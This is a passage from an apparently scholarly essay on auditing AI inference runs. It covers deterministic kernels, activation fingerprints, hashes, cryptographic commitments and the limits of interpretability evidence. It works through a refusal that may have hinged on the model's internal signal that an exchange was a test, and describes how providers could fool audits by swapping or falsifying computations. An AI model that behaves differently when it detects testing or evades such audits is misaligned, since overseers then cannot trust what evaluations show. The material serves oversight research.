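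Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the number of other requests in the batch could change the results, but their wording never did. Some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, may be exceptions. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, note that when a sub-network has limited capacity, the other text in the batch can affect which sub-networks process a token. Repeating such a run exactly could require other users' requests, which the company may have deleted.

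Hardware and software versions can also change the result. On an A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, the circuits for matrix multiplication add eight products at a time to a running total, and other GPU generations group the products differently. Cankaya also compared versions of CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software, on the same type of GPU. The vectors passing between layers differed by 1% to 5% of their length between versions 11.8 and 12.1, but were identical between 12.8 and 12.9.

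The effect of such an error on the analyst's signal depends on the error's direction. If the activation vector changes by Δh, the signal w · h changes by w · Δh. Suppose w has length 1, h has length 100 and Δh has length 1, an error of 1%. If the error points along w, the signal moves by 1.0. If it points in a random direction among 4,096 dimensions, the signal typically moves by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. The analyst can't assume that rounding errors point in random directions, and so has to measure how much the signal itself varies.

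### From rounding to different replies

Yuan and colleagues tested four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The models always chose the most likely token, so no randomness was deliberately introduced. Changing the setup had the largest effects on models that reason at length before answering. For one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 setups in BF16. For a given problem, the standard deviation of its answer length averaged about 9,000 tokens. On another set of mathematics problems, the text differed between setups for more than 90% of problems in BF16, but only 2.2% in FP32.

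Small errors have such large effects because two tokens are sometimes almost tied. In one of the researchers' examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% under one setup, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% under another. The model then continued from a different word, so every later step had a different input. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in simulated traffic. The two versions of a reply commonly agreed for hundreds of tokens but had almost nothing in common after the first difference.

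A re-run that generates its own reply can therefore end up processing a different text. Investigators can prevent this by feeding in the recorded reply instead of having the model generate each token. This doesn't affect the analyst's signal, because the model computes it on the last token of the request, before generating any of the reply.

Two runs can also produce the same text while computing different numbers. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts 50 times with different requests alongside them, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied most, but the scores from which the software computes the probabilities varied by similar amounts across the whole range.

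The conversion from scores to probabilities explains the difference. If only two tokens are plausible and the temperature is 1, a small change in the gap between their scores changes a token's probability p by about p(1 − p) times that amount. A change of 0.1 in the gap moves a probability of 0.5 by 0.025, but a probability of 0.999 by only 0.0001. After its first few words, a stock refusal probably consists mostly of near-certain tokens, so it could come out word for word the same even if the internal numbers had changed a lot.

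### Deterministic inference and its cost

The most direct remedy is to write kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab did this for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations in a forward pass that add up many numbers. According to Karvonen and colleagues, He's team had sent one prompt 1,000 times to a large Qwen model, always taking the most likely token, and received 80 different replies. Lecture slides from UNC Charlotte report that all 1,000 replies were identical with the batch-invariant kernels. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that 50 trials of each test gave one distinct output in deterministic mode and up to 18 in normal mode. Even with these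 kernels, a different type of GPU or software version may change the numbers.

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the amount of work. Gond and colleagues measured a 24% to 36% loss of throughput in SGLang. The kernels slow the system down even when few requests need determinism, because one such request forces its whole batch through them. The system produced 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 had to be deterministic. Better engineering may reduce this slowdown. Cankaya cites a loss of about 20% for the original kernels, and DeepSeek's claim that its own kernels for DeepSeek-V4 have minimal overhead.

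LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, keeps the fast kernels and corrects their occasional errors:

1. The software generates a few dozen tokens in the ordinary way, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It passes those tokens through the same model again in a block of fixed size. Because the size never changes, neither does the order of addition.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, takes the second pass's choice at that point, and discards the rest.
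4. It replaces the stored keys and values with those from the second pass and continues from there.

Users see only tokens that have passed the check. When every request had to be deterministic, the system recomputed at most 10.97% of its tokens. With one deterministic request among 11, it produced 911 tokens per second.

This design would help the analyst check claims about the request. LLM-42 processes the request in a fixed way from the start, so a later re-run on the same system should reproduce the signal on the request's last token. But the model processes most of the reply's tokens twice, perhaps with slightly different activations, so a claim about "the signal" at one of those tokens would have to specify which pass.

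Higher precision also helps. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, and with it fewer than 3.4% of problems led to different texts. Higher precision can't help with a BF16 run that has already happened, though. Recomputing that run in FP32 better estimates the result of exact arithmetic, but the analyst wants to know what number was in memory.

### Checking a run against a trusted copy

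Most past runs took place without any of these precautions. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the numbers will vary, and ask whether the differences are small enough to come from rounding. They wanted to let customers check that a provider had used the model it advertised.

Their Token-DiFR method uses the recorded text, the sampling settings and the seed. Many servers choose each token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. Anyone who has the seed can generate the same noise again. The verifier passes the recorded text through a trusted copy of the model and calculates, at each position:

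δ = (z_v + T · g_v) − (z_c + T · g_c)

Here c is the token the provider reported, and v is the token the trusted copy would have chosen. The scores are z, the noise is g, and the temperature is T. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. A small δ means the tokens were nearly tied, so rounding could have decided between them. A large δ suggests that the provider used a different model, setting or seed.

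More than 98% of tokens matched between provider and verifier. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization, which stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 to save money. Within 300 output tokens, it distinguished honest from altered runs with an AUC above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Comparing a rerun's tokens with the record is less helpful for a single short refusal. Karvonen and colleagues found that a slightly misconfigured model often chooses the same token as a correctly configured one more than 95% of the time. Suppose that a correctly configured copy agrees with the record on 98% of tokens, a misconfigured one agrees on 95%, and the tokens are independent. A ten-token refusal would then match completely 82% of the time for the correctly configured copy and 60% for the misconfigured one. A perfect match would favour the correctly configured copy by only about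 1.4 to 1.

Activations provide much more evidence per token. In Activation-DiFR, the provider multiplies an activation vector a by a random matrix P, which reduces thousands of numbers to a handful, and saves the result, f = Pa, as a fingerprint. The verifier later does the same with the recomputed vector and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so vectors that are far apart usually have fingerprints that are far apart. This test detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two output tokens, or about four for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a noisier model. Even a very short refusal is long enough for the test, but only if the provider saved the fingerprints during the run.

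A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the model wrote the reply. A provider could compose any text, pass it through the right model afterwards, and save fingerprints that match perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues call a match evidence of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity".

### Exact recomputation

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that investigators don't have to tolerate any variation if the provider records the right settings. In his experiments, ordinary serving software gave identical results to the last bit when he fixed the conditions. He lists five things to record:

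- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the format the provider used
- how the provider divided the work among GPUs
- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each forward pass.

The first four rarely change from one request to the next, and recording the batch size takes one whole number per pass. If the server mixes new requests with replies in progress, it must also record the lengths of the texts in the batch. An investigator also needs the temperature and the seed to repeat the choice of tokens.

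Investigators could repeat some runs without the original type of GPU, even after it had gone out of use. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates each rounding step of four types of Nvidia GPU: the A100, L40, L40S and H100. He tested it on the activations of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. In the attention part of a layer, on a 4,000-token text, all 71 million numbers he compared were identical.

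Some kernels for heavily compressed models are an exception. They let cores add to the same total in whatever order they finish, so their results vary between identical runs. Cankaya traced the variation in one large model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, to this cause. His program also doesn't yet imitate the proprietary kernels that texts of under 250 tokens sometimes trigger on H100-type GPUs. A request for a script that deletes access logs could easily be that short. Short requests are also more sensitive to batch size, which in his tests stopped affecting prompt processing once prompts exceeded about 4,000 tokens.

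When a computation can be repeated exactly, even a very small record of it is useful. A cryptographic hash is a short string that anyone can compute from data, and changing even one bit of the data almost certainly changes the hash. Cankaya suggests storing the hash of one late vector, such as the last layer's vector at the last token, because that vector depends on nearly everything the model computed before it. A common type of hash takes 32 bytes, whereas storing the vectors from every layer of a 2,000-token exchange took 524 MB.

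A hash could also help recover a lost setting. Suppose nobody recorded the batch size when the server processed the request for the script. An investigator could try one batch size after another until the hash matched. If two sizes gave the same hash, the signal would almost certainly be the same for both, so she wouldn't need to know which was right. But the provider would have to take the hash at the last token of the request, because a hash taken 200 tokens into the reply would depend on 200 more batch sizes, and she couldn't search all the combinations.

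### Proofs for auditors without the weights

All of these checks require the weights, which companies often keep secret. Cryptographic methods let a provider convince an auditor, without revealing the weights, that it carried out a calculation.

In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the provider publishes a commitment to its model in advance. A commitment hides its contents but prevents anyone from changing them later. During each run, the provider also commits to the scores from which it chose the tokens. An auditor sends requests that look like any other user's, then requires the provider to show, with proof, that the committed scores led to the reply and how far they were from those of a full-precision version of the model.

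The prototype did the checking in a protected area of a processor, called a TDX enclave, rather than with a purely mathematical proof. Checking took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference, but only audited requests need it, so the provider lost no more than about 1% of its throughput.

IMMACULATE tests a provider's general conduct. When Guo and colleagues secretly ran models at 8-bit precision, their test flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of the requests, depending on the model and the questions. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence about any one request, and an auditor has to test many. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test detects 1% of those, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Someone investigating the refusal has only one run to examine, so they can't gain confidence this way.

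Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, come closer to certifying a single run. The provider divides the computation into chunks, roughly two per layer, and commits to the activations at every boundary between them. It learns which chunks it must prove only after it has committed, so it can't compute just those chunks honestly. It always proves the first and last chunks, which connect the proof to the prompt and the answer.

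| Model | Chunks proved | Time to commit and prove |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | All 47 | 1,256 seconds |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 7 of 47 | 277 seconds |
| Llama-2-70B | 5 of 163 | 1,259 seconds |

These runs allowed texts of at most eight tokens. For Llama-2-70B, computing the run in the whole-number arithmetic that the proof requires took another 48,706 seconds, or about 13.5 hours. If exactly one interior chunk had been wrong, the sample would have had a 3/161 chance, or 1.9%, of including it.

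Lim and Yong also tested how consistently their own system gave the same result when rerun. They set up the same TinyLlama model ten times and each time ran one input three times on a GPU, comparing the second and third results with the first. The results matched token for token in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The model and its settings appeared identical each time, and Lim and Yong attribute the differences to the order in which the GPU did its arithmetic.

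The whole-number version is also a somewhat different model. It agreed with the floating-point TinyLlama on the most likely next token at about 85% of positions. If a company answers a user with the floating-point model and later proves a run of the whole-number version, the proof is about the later run. Lim and Yong say that such a proof is not evidence that the earlier run took place.

The commitments may be more useful to an investigator than the proofs. If one of the boundaries follows layer 20 and the provider committed to the activations from the run that answered the user, it can't later substitute another vector. If it also kept those activations, it could reveal them for anyone to check against the commitment. The investigator would then have a full record whose origin the provider couldn't easily dispute.

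### What a match proves

A re-run is a new event. It creates new activations, on another day and usually on another machine, and doesn't bring back the old ones. To get from the new run to the old one, the analyst needs an argument:

1. In the re-run, this program gave a signal of 4.10 on this input under these conditions.
2. Under these conditions, the program always gives the same signal, to within a known error.
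3. The original run executed the same program on the same input under the same conditions.
4. So the original signal was 4.10, to within that error.

The re-run establishes the first premise, and repeating it supports the second. The third is a claim about the past, so the analyst can support it only with something that survives from the original run, such as an output that the re-run matches. A match is stronger evidence the less likely it would have been if the third premise were false. Ten matching words of a stock refusal are weak evidence, because many other models and settings would have produced the same words. Matching fingerprints are much stronger evidence, and a matching hash is close to conclusive evidence that the hashed numbers were the same.

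A hash can reveal hardware faults that don't show in the text. If a flipped bit had halved the signal, it would almost certainly have changed the last layer's vector too, so a correct re-run would have produced a different hash.

The timing of the record also matters. If a company computes a hash after a dispute begins, the hash may come from a new run that the company chose because it looked good. A commitment made during the original run and lodged with someone else rules this out. Lim and Yong show that if the choice of chunks depended only on the provider's own commitments, the provider could easily cheat by falsifying a boundary, seeing which chunks it would have to prove, and trying again until the sample missed the false ones. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. They therefore recommend that an outside service accept exactly one set of commitments for each request before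 anyone can know which chunks the provider must prove.

Even an early commitment shows only that somebody carried out a certain computation by a certain time. It doesn't show that the user's reply came from that computation. Ordinary server logs are probably enough to settle this for a company investigating its own incident, but a regulator who suspects the company would want more evidence.

A failed match may mean that the provider used another model, or that the investigator has the wrong batch size. If the provider recorded all of Cankaya's settings, a wrong batch size is much less plausible. Sampling new replies from an edited transcript is a separate exercise, since it deliberately drops the third premise to find out what would change the model's behaviour.

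### A signal of 3.02 and a signal of 4.10

Suppose nobody saved a hash or the batch size, and a re-run of the refusal gives a signal of 3.02 against a threshold of 3.00. The analyst repeats the run with different batch sizes and on each type of GPU the company was using at the time. The results have a standard deviation of 0.05.

If the original run was like one more draw from the same spread, she can calculate the probability that its signal exceeded the threshold. Let m be the average of n re-runs, and let Φ(x) be the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than x standard deviations above its mean. If the spread is roughly normal and she had no earlier information about the average, then:

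P(original signal > 3.00) = Φ((m − 3.00) / (0.05 × √(1 + 1/n)))

With a single re-run at 3.02, the probability is 61%. If the average is still 3.02 after 100 re-runs, the probability is 65%, and it stays below 66% however many more she adds. More re-runs let her estimate the average more precisely, but the original was a single run and could have fallen on either side of the threshold.

After enough repeats, she is entitled to claim that this request pushes the signal above 3.00 in about two thirds of runs. She may also say that the signal in the original run was close to the threshold, probably between 2.92 and 3.12. She may not assert that it exceeded 3.00, and under Jülich's rule the entry is Undetermined. Realists and anti-realists can agree on this entry, although they disagree about whether the claim is nevertheless either true or false.

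Repeats can also mislead her. If she always used the same GPU and batch size, she would probably get 3.02 every time, to the last bit. A thousand identical results would show only what happens at that batch size, though they would look like overwhelming evidence.

A record of the original run's settings could settle the question when repeated runs can't. Suppose an engineer finds a server log showing that the original run was in a batch of 12 on an H100, and a re-run with exactly those settings gives a signal of 2.98. If the analyst also has good evidence for the other settings, she should conclude that the original signal did not exceed 3.00, even though most of her earlier re-runs did.

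Suppose instead that the first re-run had given 4.10, with the same standard deviation of 0.05. The threshold of 3.00 would be 22 standard deviations away, and no plausible batch size would change the signal that much. The analyst could then assert that the original signal exceeded 3.00 without knowing the batch size, provided she had good evidence that the weights and the input were the same. She still couldn't say that the signal was exactly 4.10, but she could reasonably say it was between 4.0 and 4.2 if further re-runs averaged 4.10.

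More repeats would hardly help in this case either, because the remaining doubt is about whether she has the right input and weights, not about rounding. The log may have omitted a system prompt, or the company may have changed the weights that week. If she puts the chance of such a mistake at 1%, it will still be 1% after ten thousand re-runs.

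## What activations can establish about a mechanism

Suppose an analyst has the weights and every activation from the refusal, which either the company stored or she recovered exactly with a re-run whose hash matched. This is close to the most evidence anyone could have about a finished run. It settles the value claim, because the vector h gives w · h = 4.1, which is above 3.0.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that a complete trace of a network's computation on one input is a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input. The paper calls this trace the "straightforward explanation" and says it is usually a poor one because it is neither short nor illuminating. The trace of the refusal contains the 4.1 among millions of other numbers, but it doesn't show which of them the refusal depended on,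 or whether any of them amounted to the network taking the exchange for a test.

### The price of a claim about mechanism

Researchers find out what a behaviour depends on by changing something inside the network and observing the effect. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu et al., 2026) shows which claims about a network's mechanism such experiments can establish, and how many trials this takes.

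In this theory, a mechanism θ is the rule, possibly random, that takes a system's present state to its next state. A claim has the form F(θ) > c, meaning that a quantity F, which depends on the mechanism, exceeds a threshold c. In each trial, the experimenter chooses an action, which means setting part of the system to a certain state, letting it run, and recording certain components. A certificate is a rule for when to stop and assert the claim. It has error level α if, whenever the claim is false, the probability that it ever asserts the claim is at most α.

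What makes a claim hard to certify is a rival mechanism for which the claim is false but which produces almost the same data. Let Pₐ(θ) be the probabilities of the outcomes of action a under mechanism θ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P ‖ Q) is the average evidence, in natural logarithms, that one trial gives for P over Q when P is correct. The information distance is then:

D*(θ) = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ wₐ · KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′))

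Here wₐ is the share of trials spent on action a, and θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that make the claim false, including those on the boundary of that set. The experimenter picks the best mix of actions, and the mechanism in that set most similar to the true one then determines how much she learns per trial.

If D* is zero, no certificate can assert the claim with a probability above α, however many trials the experimenter runs. If D* is above zero, every certificate that is sure to eventually assert the claim needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average. The formula makes sense because an error level of α requires evidence of about 1/α to 1, or ln(1/α) on a logarithmic scale, and evidence accumulates at a rate of D* per trial. He and his colleagues also prove that an experimenter who knows nothing about the mechanism in advance can get close to this minimum when α is very small.

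With α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3.0, so a D* of 0.01 means at least 300 trials. Suppose an analyst wants to certify that lowering the test signal makes the model comply with more than 90% of requests like this one. If the true figure is 94%, D* is about 0.0102 and she needs at least 293 trials. If it is 91%, she needs about 5,200, because the number of trials rises roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true figure and 90%. The certificates that He and colleagues tested on claims of this form needed between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum number of trials.

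### Behaviour and incomplete recordings

The researchers first tried the theory on integrated information, written φ, which one theory of consciousness identifies with consciousness. Critics dispute whether that theory of consciousness is scientific. The researchers chose φ as a difficult test case because it depends on a system's internal organisation and they could calculate it exactly in small networks. Roughly, φ measures how much less a system would constrain its own past and next states if it were cut into parts in the least damaging way. A chain in which each unit only passes a signal to the next has a φ of zero, because the first unit receives nothing from the others, so cutting the connections into that unit loses nothing.

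They compared such a chain with a recurrent network of four units, each of which takes input from the other three and outputs, with some noise, whether an odd number of them are on. In both systems, the output two steps after the input matches it 57.8% of the time, regardless of the other units' starting states. Yet φ is 0.28 bits in the recurrent network and 0 in the chain. If an observer only sets the input and reads the output at that moment, D* is zero, and more trials would not help distinguish the systems. Recording a single interior unit does distinguish them, giving odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

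A proof by He and colleagues shows that every recurrent network of this type has a feed-forward counterpart with a φ of zero that matches its behaviour at any one chosen delay. The match holds only at that delay. If the chosen delay is two steps, for example, the outputs differ after one step or three.

Recording most of a network's units may not be enough to determine φ either. Suppose the experimenter sets all four units of the recurrent network, lets it take one step, and records only three. The units update independently, so the reliability of the fourth has no effect on what the other three do in that step. Depending on that reliability, φ could be anything from 0 to 1.13 bits, and the recordings would look the same. A valid 95% confidence interval must contain both extremes at least 90% of the time, so its average width is at least 0.9 × 1.13, or about 1.02 bits. The largest possible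 φ for four units is 1.21 bits, so the interval rules out very little at any sample size.

A different experiment can determine what a given recording leaves open. The fourth unit has influenced the others by the second step, so a later reading can reveal its reliability. In a five-unit network with two hidden units, even long recordings depend only on the product of two numbers called fidelities. Fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore produce the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5, since both pairs multiply to 0.32, but an experimenter can distinguish them by setting the value of one hidden unit once.

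This remedy doesn't work for old logs. If a company logged only some of a model's components and later lost the weights, nobody can set or recompute the unlogged components, so a claim that depends on them may be undecidable even with logs from a million runs.

A claim about the value of φ can be hard to establish even when φ is well above the claimed threshold, because φ can jump when the mechanism changes very slightly. Near one such jump, φ always exceeded 0.5 bits by about 0.39 bits, but D* was only 0.594h², where h was the distance to the jump. The minimum number of trials therefore rises from about 3,200 at h = 0.04 to about 13 million at h = 0.000625.

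### Circuits with the same accuracy

Interpretability researchers more often ask about circuits, small sets of components that carry out a task. To test a set, they use an interchange intervention. They run the network on two inputs that call for different answers, copy the set's activations from the second run into the first, and check whether the first run now gives the second input's answer. He et al. define circuit size as the size of the smallest set that passes this test more than, say, 90% of the time.

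Thirty small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, learned to report with 100% accuracy whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones. Ten had circuits of two units, nineteen had circuits of three, and one had a circuit of four. Circuit size also varied among language models. To choose the right name to complete a sentence, GPT-2 Small needed three attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier text. Five models with the same architecture, trained by one recipe from different random seeds, needed two each.

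For larger models, the researchers registered each claim before testing it, along with a predicted range for the number of interventions needed to certify it. They audited seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220 of 223 claims that a certain number of heads was enough. The certificates took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, and 89% of these counts fell within the predicted range. In one family of models, size and accuracy were poor guides to the circuit. For recalling capital cities, the model with 1.5 billion parameters had a circuit of exactly two heads, while the models with 0.5 and 3 billion had circuits of exactly three.

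These numbers identify a circuit only in a limited sense. Researchers can show that three heads are enough by finding one set of three that works, but to show that no pair is enough they must rule out every pair, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. Neither result excludes a second set of three that works equally well. In the five retrained versions of GPT-2 Small, however, He et al. checked all 10,296 pairs of heads and found only one working pair in each model.

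They also audited refusals in five models, looking for a direction in the activations whose removal would stop the model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. With 120 to 200 interventions per model, they certified that one existed. The models refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests before the direction was removed and at most 1.4% afterward. Adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests.

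This is strong evidence about what refusals in those models depend on. But these results are all rates over many prompts, so an analyst who had one for her own model would still have to show that it applies to a particular request the model refused.

### From a new run to the old one

With a full record and the weights, she can make that connection more directly. She replaces the stored vector h with h − 2.1w, which lowers the signal from 4.1 to 2.0 if w has length 1, and computes onward from layer 20. If the model now writes the script, she has learned what happens in a run with a signal of 2.0. The original run had a signal of 4.1, so "the refusal needed the signal" is a counterfactual about that run.

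Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about mechanisms by Judea Pearl's causal ladder, using refusals as their example. The first rung covers correlations, such as a layer's activations predicting refusals. The second covers the effects of interventions, such as how often the model refuses when researchers alter that layer. The third covers counterfactual claims, which are about what a change would have done in one particular case. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one, and Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable "without controlled supervision".

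That seems too pessimistic for the analyst's narrow claim. A doctor can't treat the same patient at the same moment both with and without a drug. The analyst can keep the weights, the input, the random numbers and every activation before the edit exactly as they were. Four things then entitle her to move from the new run to the old one:

- good evidence that the original run executed this program on this input with these settings
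- a control run, in which she uses the same editing software but leaves the signal at 4.1, and which reproduces the original reply and later activations
- the original seed, used in the same way
- an edit that makes the change the claim describes and no other.

The control run is important because editing software may use different kernels, and the resulting rounding differences alone could change a close decision. If all four conditions hold, we can calculate what the run would have done with the edited vector. Even Dummett's anti-realist can accept the result, since Dummett allowed that a conditional about a decision procedure has a definite answer.

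Without the seed, new runs can leave it very uncertain whether this refusal needed the signal. Suppose the server sampled tokens at random, and repeated runs show a 60% chance of refusal with the signal at 4.1 and a 50% chance with it at 2.0. Out of every 100 seeds, 60 lead to a refusal with the high signal and 50 with the low one. Those two groups could share as few as 10 seeds or as many as 50, so between 10 and 50 of the 60 refusals with the high signal would not have happened with the low one. The probability that this refusal needed the signal could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 83%. More runs with fresh seeds would make the 60% and 50% more precise but would hardly narrow that range.

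She can run each new seed twice, once with each signal, and count the seeds that produce a refusal both times. If there are 45, then the other 15 of the 60 refusals needed the signal, and the probability that this run's refusal needed it is 25%. With the original seed, she could check this run directly instead of estimating a probability.

The last condition, about the edit, is the hardest to meet. Subtracting 2.1w is only one way to lower the signal, and it may produce a vector that no real request would. She could instead copy in the layer's activations from a similar request that nobody would mistake for a test, but that would change much more than the signal. If one edit leads the model to comply and the other doesn't, each result shows what that edit does, but neither shows by itself what would have happened "if the model had not taken the exchange for a test".

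### False accounts that pass the test

Causal abstraction is a common way to decide which edit corresponds to an idea such as "taking it for a test". The researcher writes a simple algorithm that might explain the behaviour and looks for a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. If changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network, the network counts as implementing the algorithm.

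Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is too easy to pass if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Under fairly weak assumptions, any network then implements any algorithm. They found maps with 100% accuracy on the name-completion task even in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Allowing only linear maps avoids this result, but networks may store some information non-linearly, and the researchers know of no principled way to choose how complicated a map may be. They also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, so a simple map that works is better evidence than a complicated one.

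It is still not proof, because *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also join two directions that are unrelated in the model's own computation. Suppose a model like the one in the refusal example has an activation with two components, (x, y). x is 1 for requests that look like tests and −1 for others, and no later layer uses it. y controls refusals, and the model refuses when y is above zero. The model replies to both a test request at (1, −0.5) and an ordinary request at (−1, −0.5).

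Suppose a search returns the diagonal direction as the model's representation of a test. The two requests differ by (2, 0), and the part of that difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Copying that part from the test request into the ordinary one gives (0, 0.5). Since y is now positive, the model refuses. The swap seems to show that representing a request as a test causes refusals, although this model never uses its information about tests.

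In this example you can see the mistake from the model's ordinary behaviour, because the model complies with the test request too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also found a case where you can't see the mistake this way. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and it might do so by storing whether to carry a one. The sum of 27 and 64 involves a carry and the sum of 18 and 11 doesn't, so copying the second sum's "no carry" into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Swaps along one direction had a strong effect of the predicted kind. But removing the two-dimensional space that contained this direction only reduced accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, so although the direction could control the carry, the model apparently did almost all its additions without it.

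The researchers acknowledge that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so a small drop doesn't prove that the part was unused. They also looked at where ordinary inputs lay. For a feature the model used to match verbs to singular and plural subjects, the inputs already lay on the side that produced the corresponding verb. For the carry, both kinds of sum lay in a neutral region, and only the swaps moved them out of it.

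The analyst should make similar checks. Her direction w separates tests from other requests, but it may also point partly along a direction r that controls refusals. Subtracting 2.1w would then lower the activation along both directions, and the model would comply for a reason unrelated to tests. To check this, she can remove the part of w that lies along r and repeat the edit. If the model still complies, the refusal probably depended on the test signal.

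### Whether there is a mechanism to find

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are realists about mechanisms. They hold that a trained network that works well on new data contains an explanation of its own behaviour. This "ur-explanation" consists of the computations the network performs on its learned representations. A researcher's account can match the network's outputs and still be wrong about the steps in between. An account is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own, layer by layer.

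One argument for trusting accounts of a network's mechanism adapts an argument from the philosophy of science, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. By the same reasoning, a network's success on new data would be a miracle if its internal structure corresponded to nothing in the world. The reasoning also extends to researchers' accounts of networks. If an account predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions confirm that those activations are representations, then on this argument it would be a miracle if the account were badly wrong.

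The work on causal abstraction weakens this second step. A search that tries many maps and keeps the one that does best under interventions will succeed without any miracle, as it did in models with random weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do require more than successful swaps. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they count activations as representing a property only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and the activations could misrepresent the property. The model does not seem to use the carry direction in this way. The example therefore does not refute their realism, but success under interventions is weaker evidence that an account is true than the argument implies.

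Ayonrinde and Jaburi also maintain that the ur-explanation is unique, but the argument supports this claim less. A network's success may show that it contains real structure without showing that only one description of that structure is correct. They themselves accept that the best explanation depends partly on the interpreter's concepts, her purposes and how much precision she wants.

Williams and colleagues reject the search for a single true way of dividing a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating one level as the real one, and they think interpretability researchers should do the same. Sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into a list of features, give coarser or finer lists depending on their settings. One setting might produce a single feature for tests, while another might produce separate features for coding exercises,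 safety evaluations and trick questions. On this view, we would not need to decide which of these features the refusal "really" involved, just as we don't need to decide whether a man's heart failed or his heart cells did.

Joshi and colleagues recommend a way to write claims without taking sides, which is to state the exact quantity being estimated, the kinds of intervention allowed, and the equivalence class, meaning the set of hypotheses that the evidence can't tell apart. They compare such hypotheses to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Which hypotheses count as equivalent therefore depends on what the researcher can do to the system, and may change when she gets a better tool.

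The analyst might write, "At layer 20, on the last token of the request, lowering the signal along w to 2.0 changes the reply from refusal to compliance. These experiments don't distinguish a representation of tests from a representation of artificial-looking requests." A realist and a pluralist could both accept this claim. It is much weaker than "the model refused because it took the exchange for a test", but her evidence supports nothing stronger.

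Claims about content are harder still to establish because, as Chalmers acknowledges, working out a system's attitudes from its internal states would require a theory of what gives those states their content, and no complete theory exists. Most candidates appeal to what a state carries information about, how the system uses it, or both. Some give special weight to what the state correlated with during evolution or learning. If those theories are right, an analyst needs facts about the network's training as well as the run, and two networks with identical weights and activations could represent different things because they learned from different data.

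In an experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. People with complete access to the model may agree about every reply and still disagree about whether it represents the tower as being in Rome, because they disagree about how consistent its replies would have to be for that.

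### Lost evidence and open standards

Some of these gaps exist because people didn't save the information needed to fill them. Saving the seed would have given a yes or no instead of a range of 17% to 83%, and recording the fourth unit would have narrowed the possible values of φ. These cases resemble the ties that Turner describes in historical science.

Other questions would remain even if the company had kept everything. Suppose the test signal and the harm signal were both high during the refusal. The model still refuses when the analyst lowers either signal alone, but it complies when she lowers both. The refusal therefore didn't depend on either one in particular. She may still be able to investigate whether the test signal *produced* the refusal, because the harm signal might have blocked the later steps that respond to the test signal. But suppose she follows every step and finds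 that both signals fed into the refusal equally, each strongly enough to cause it alone. Some people will say that both produced it, and others that neither did, since the model would still have refused if either one had been removed. They agree about every number in the run and about what every edit would do, so no further experiment could settle the disagreement.

In the terms of He and colleagues, if two accounts predict the same data for every possible action, no design can give evidence for one over the other. A strict realist may still insist that one of them is the true account of the mechanism. This is harder to defend than realism about the deleted signal, because an ordinary measurement during the run would have shown what the signal was, whereas the realist can't describe any measurement that would have decided between the two accounts.

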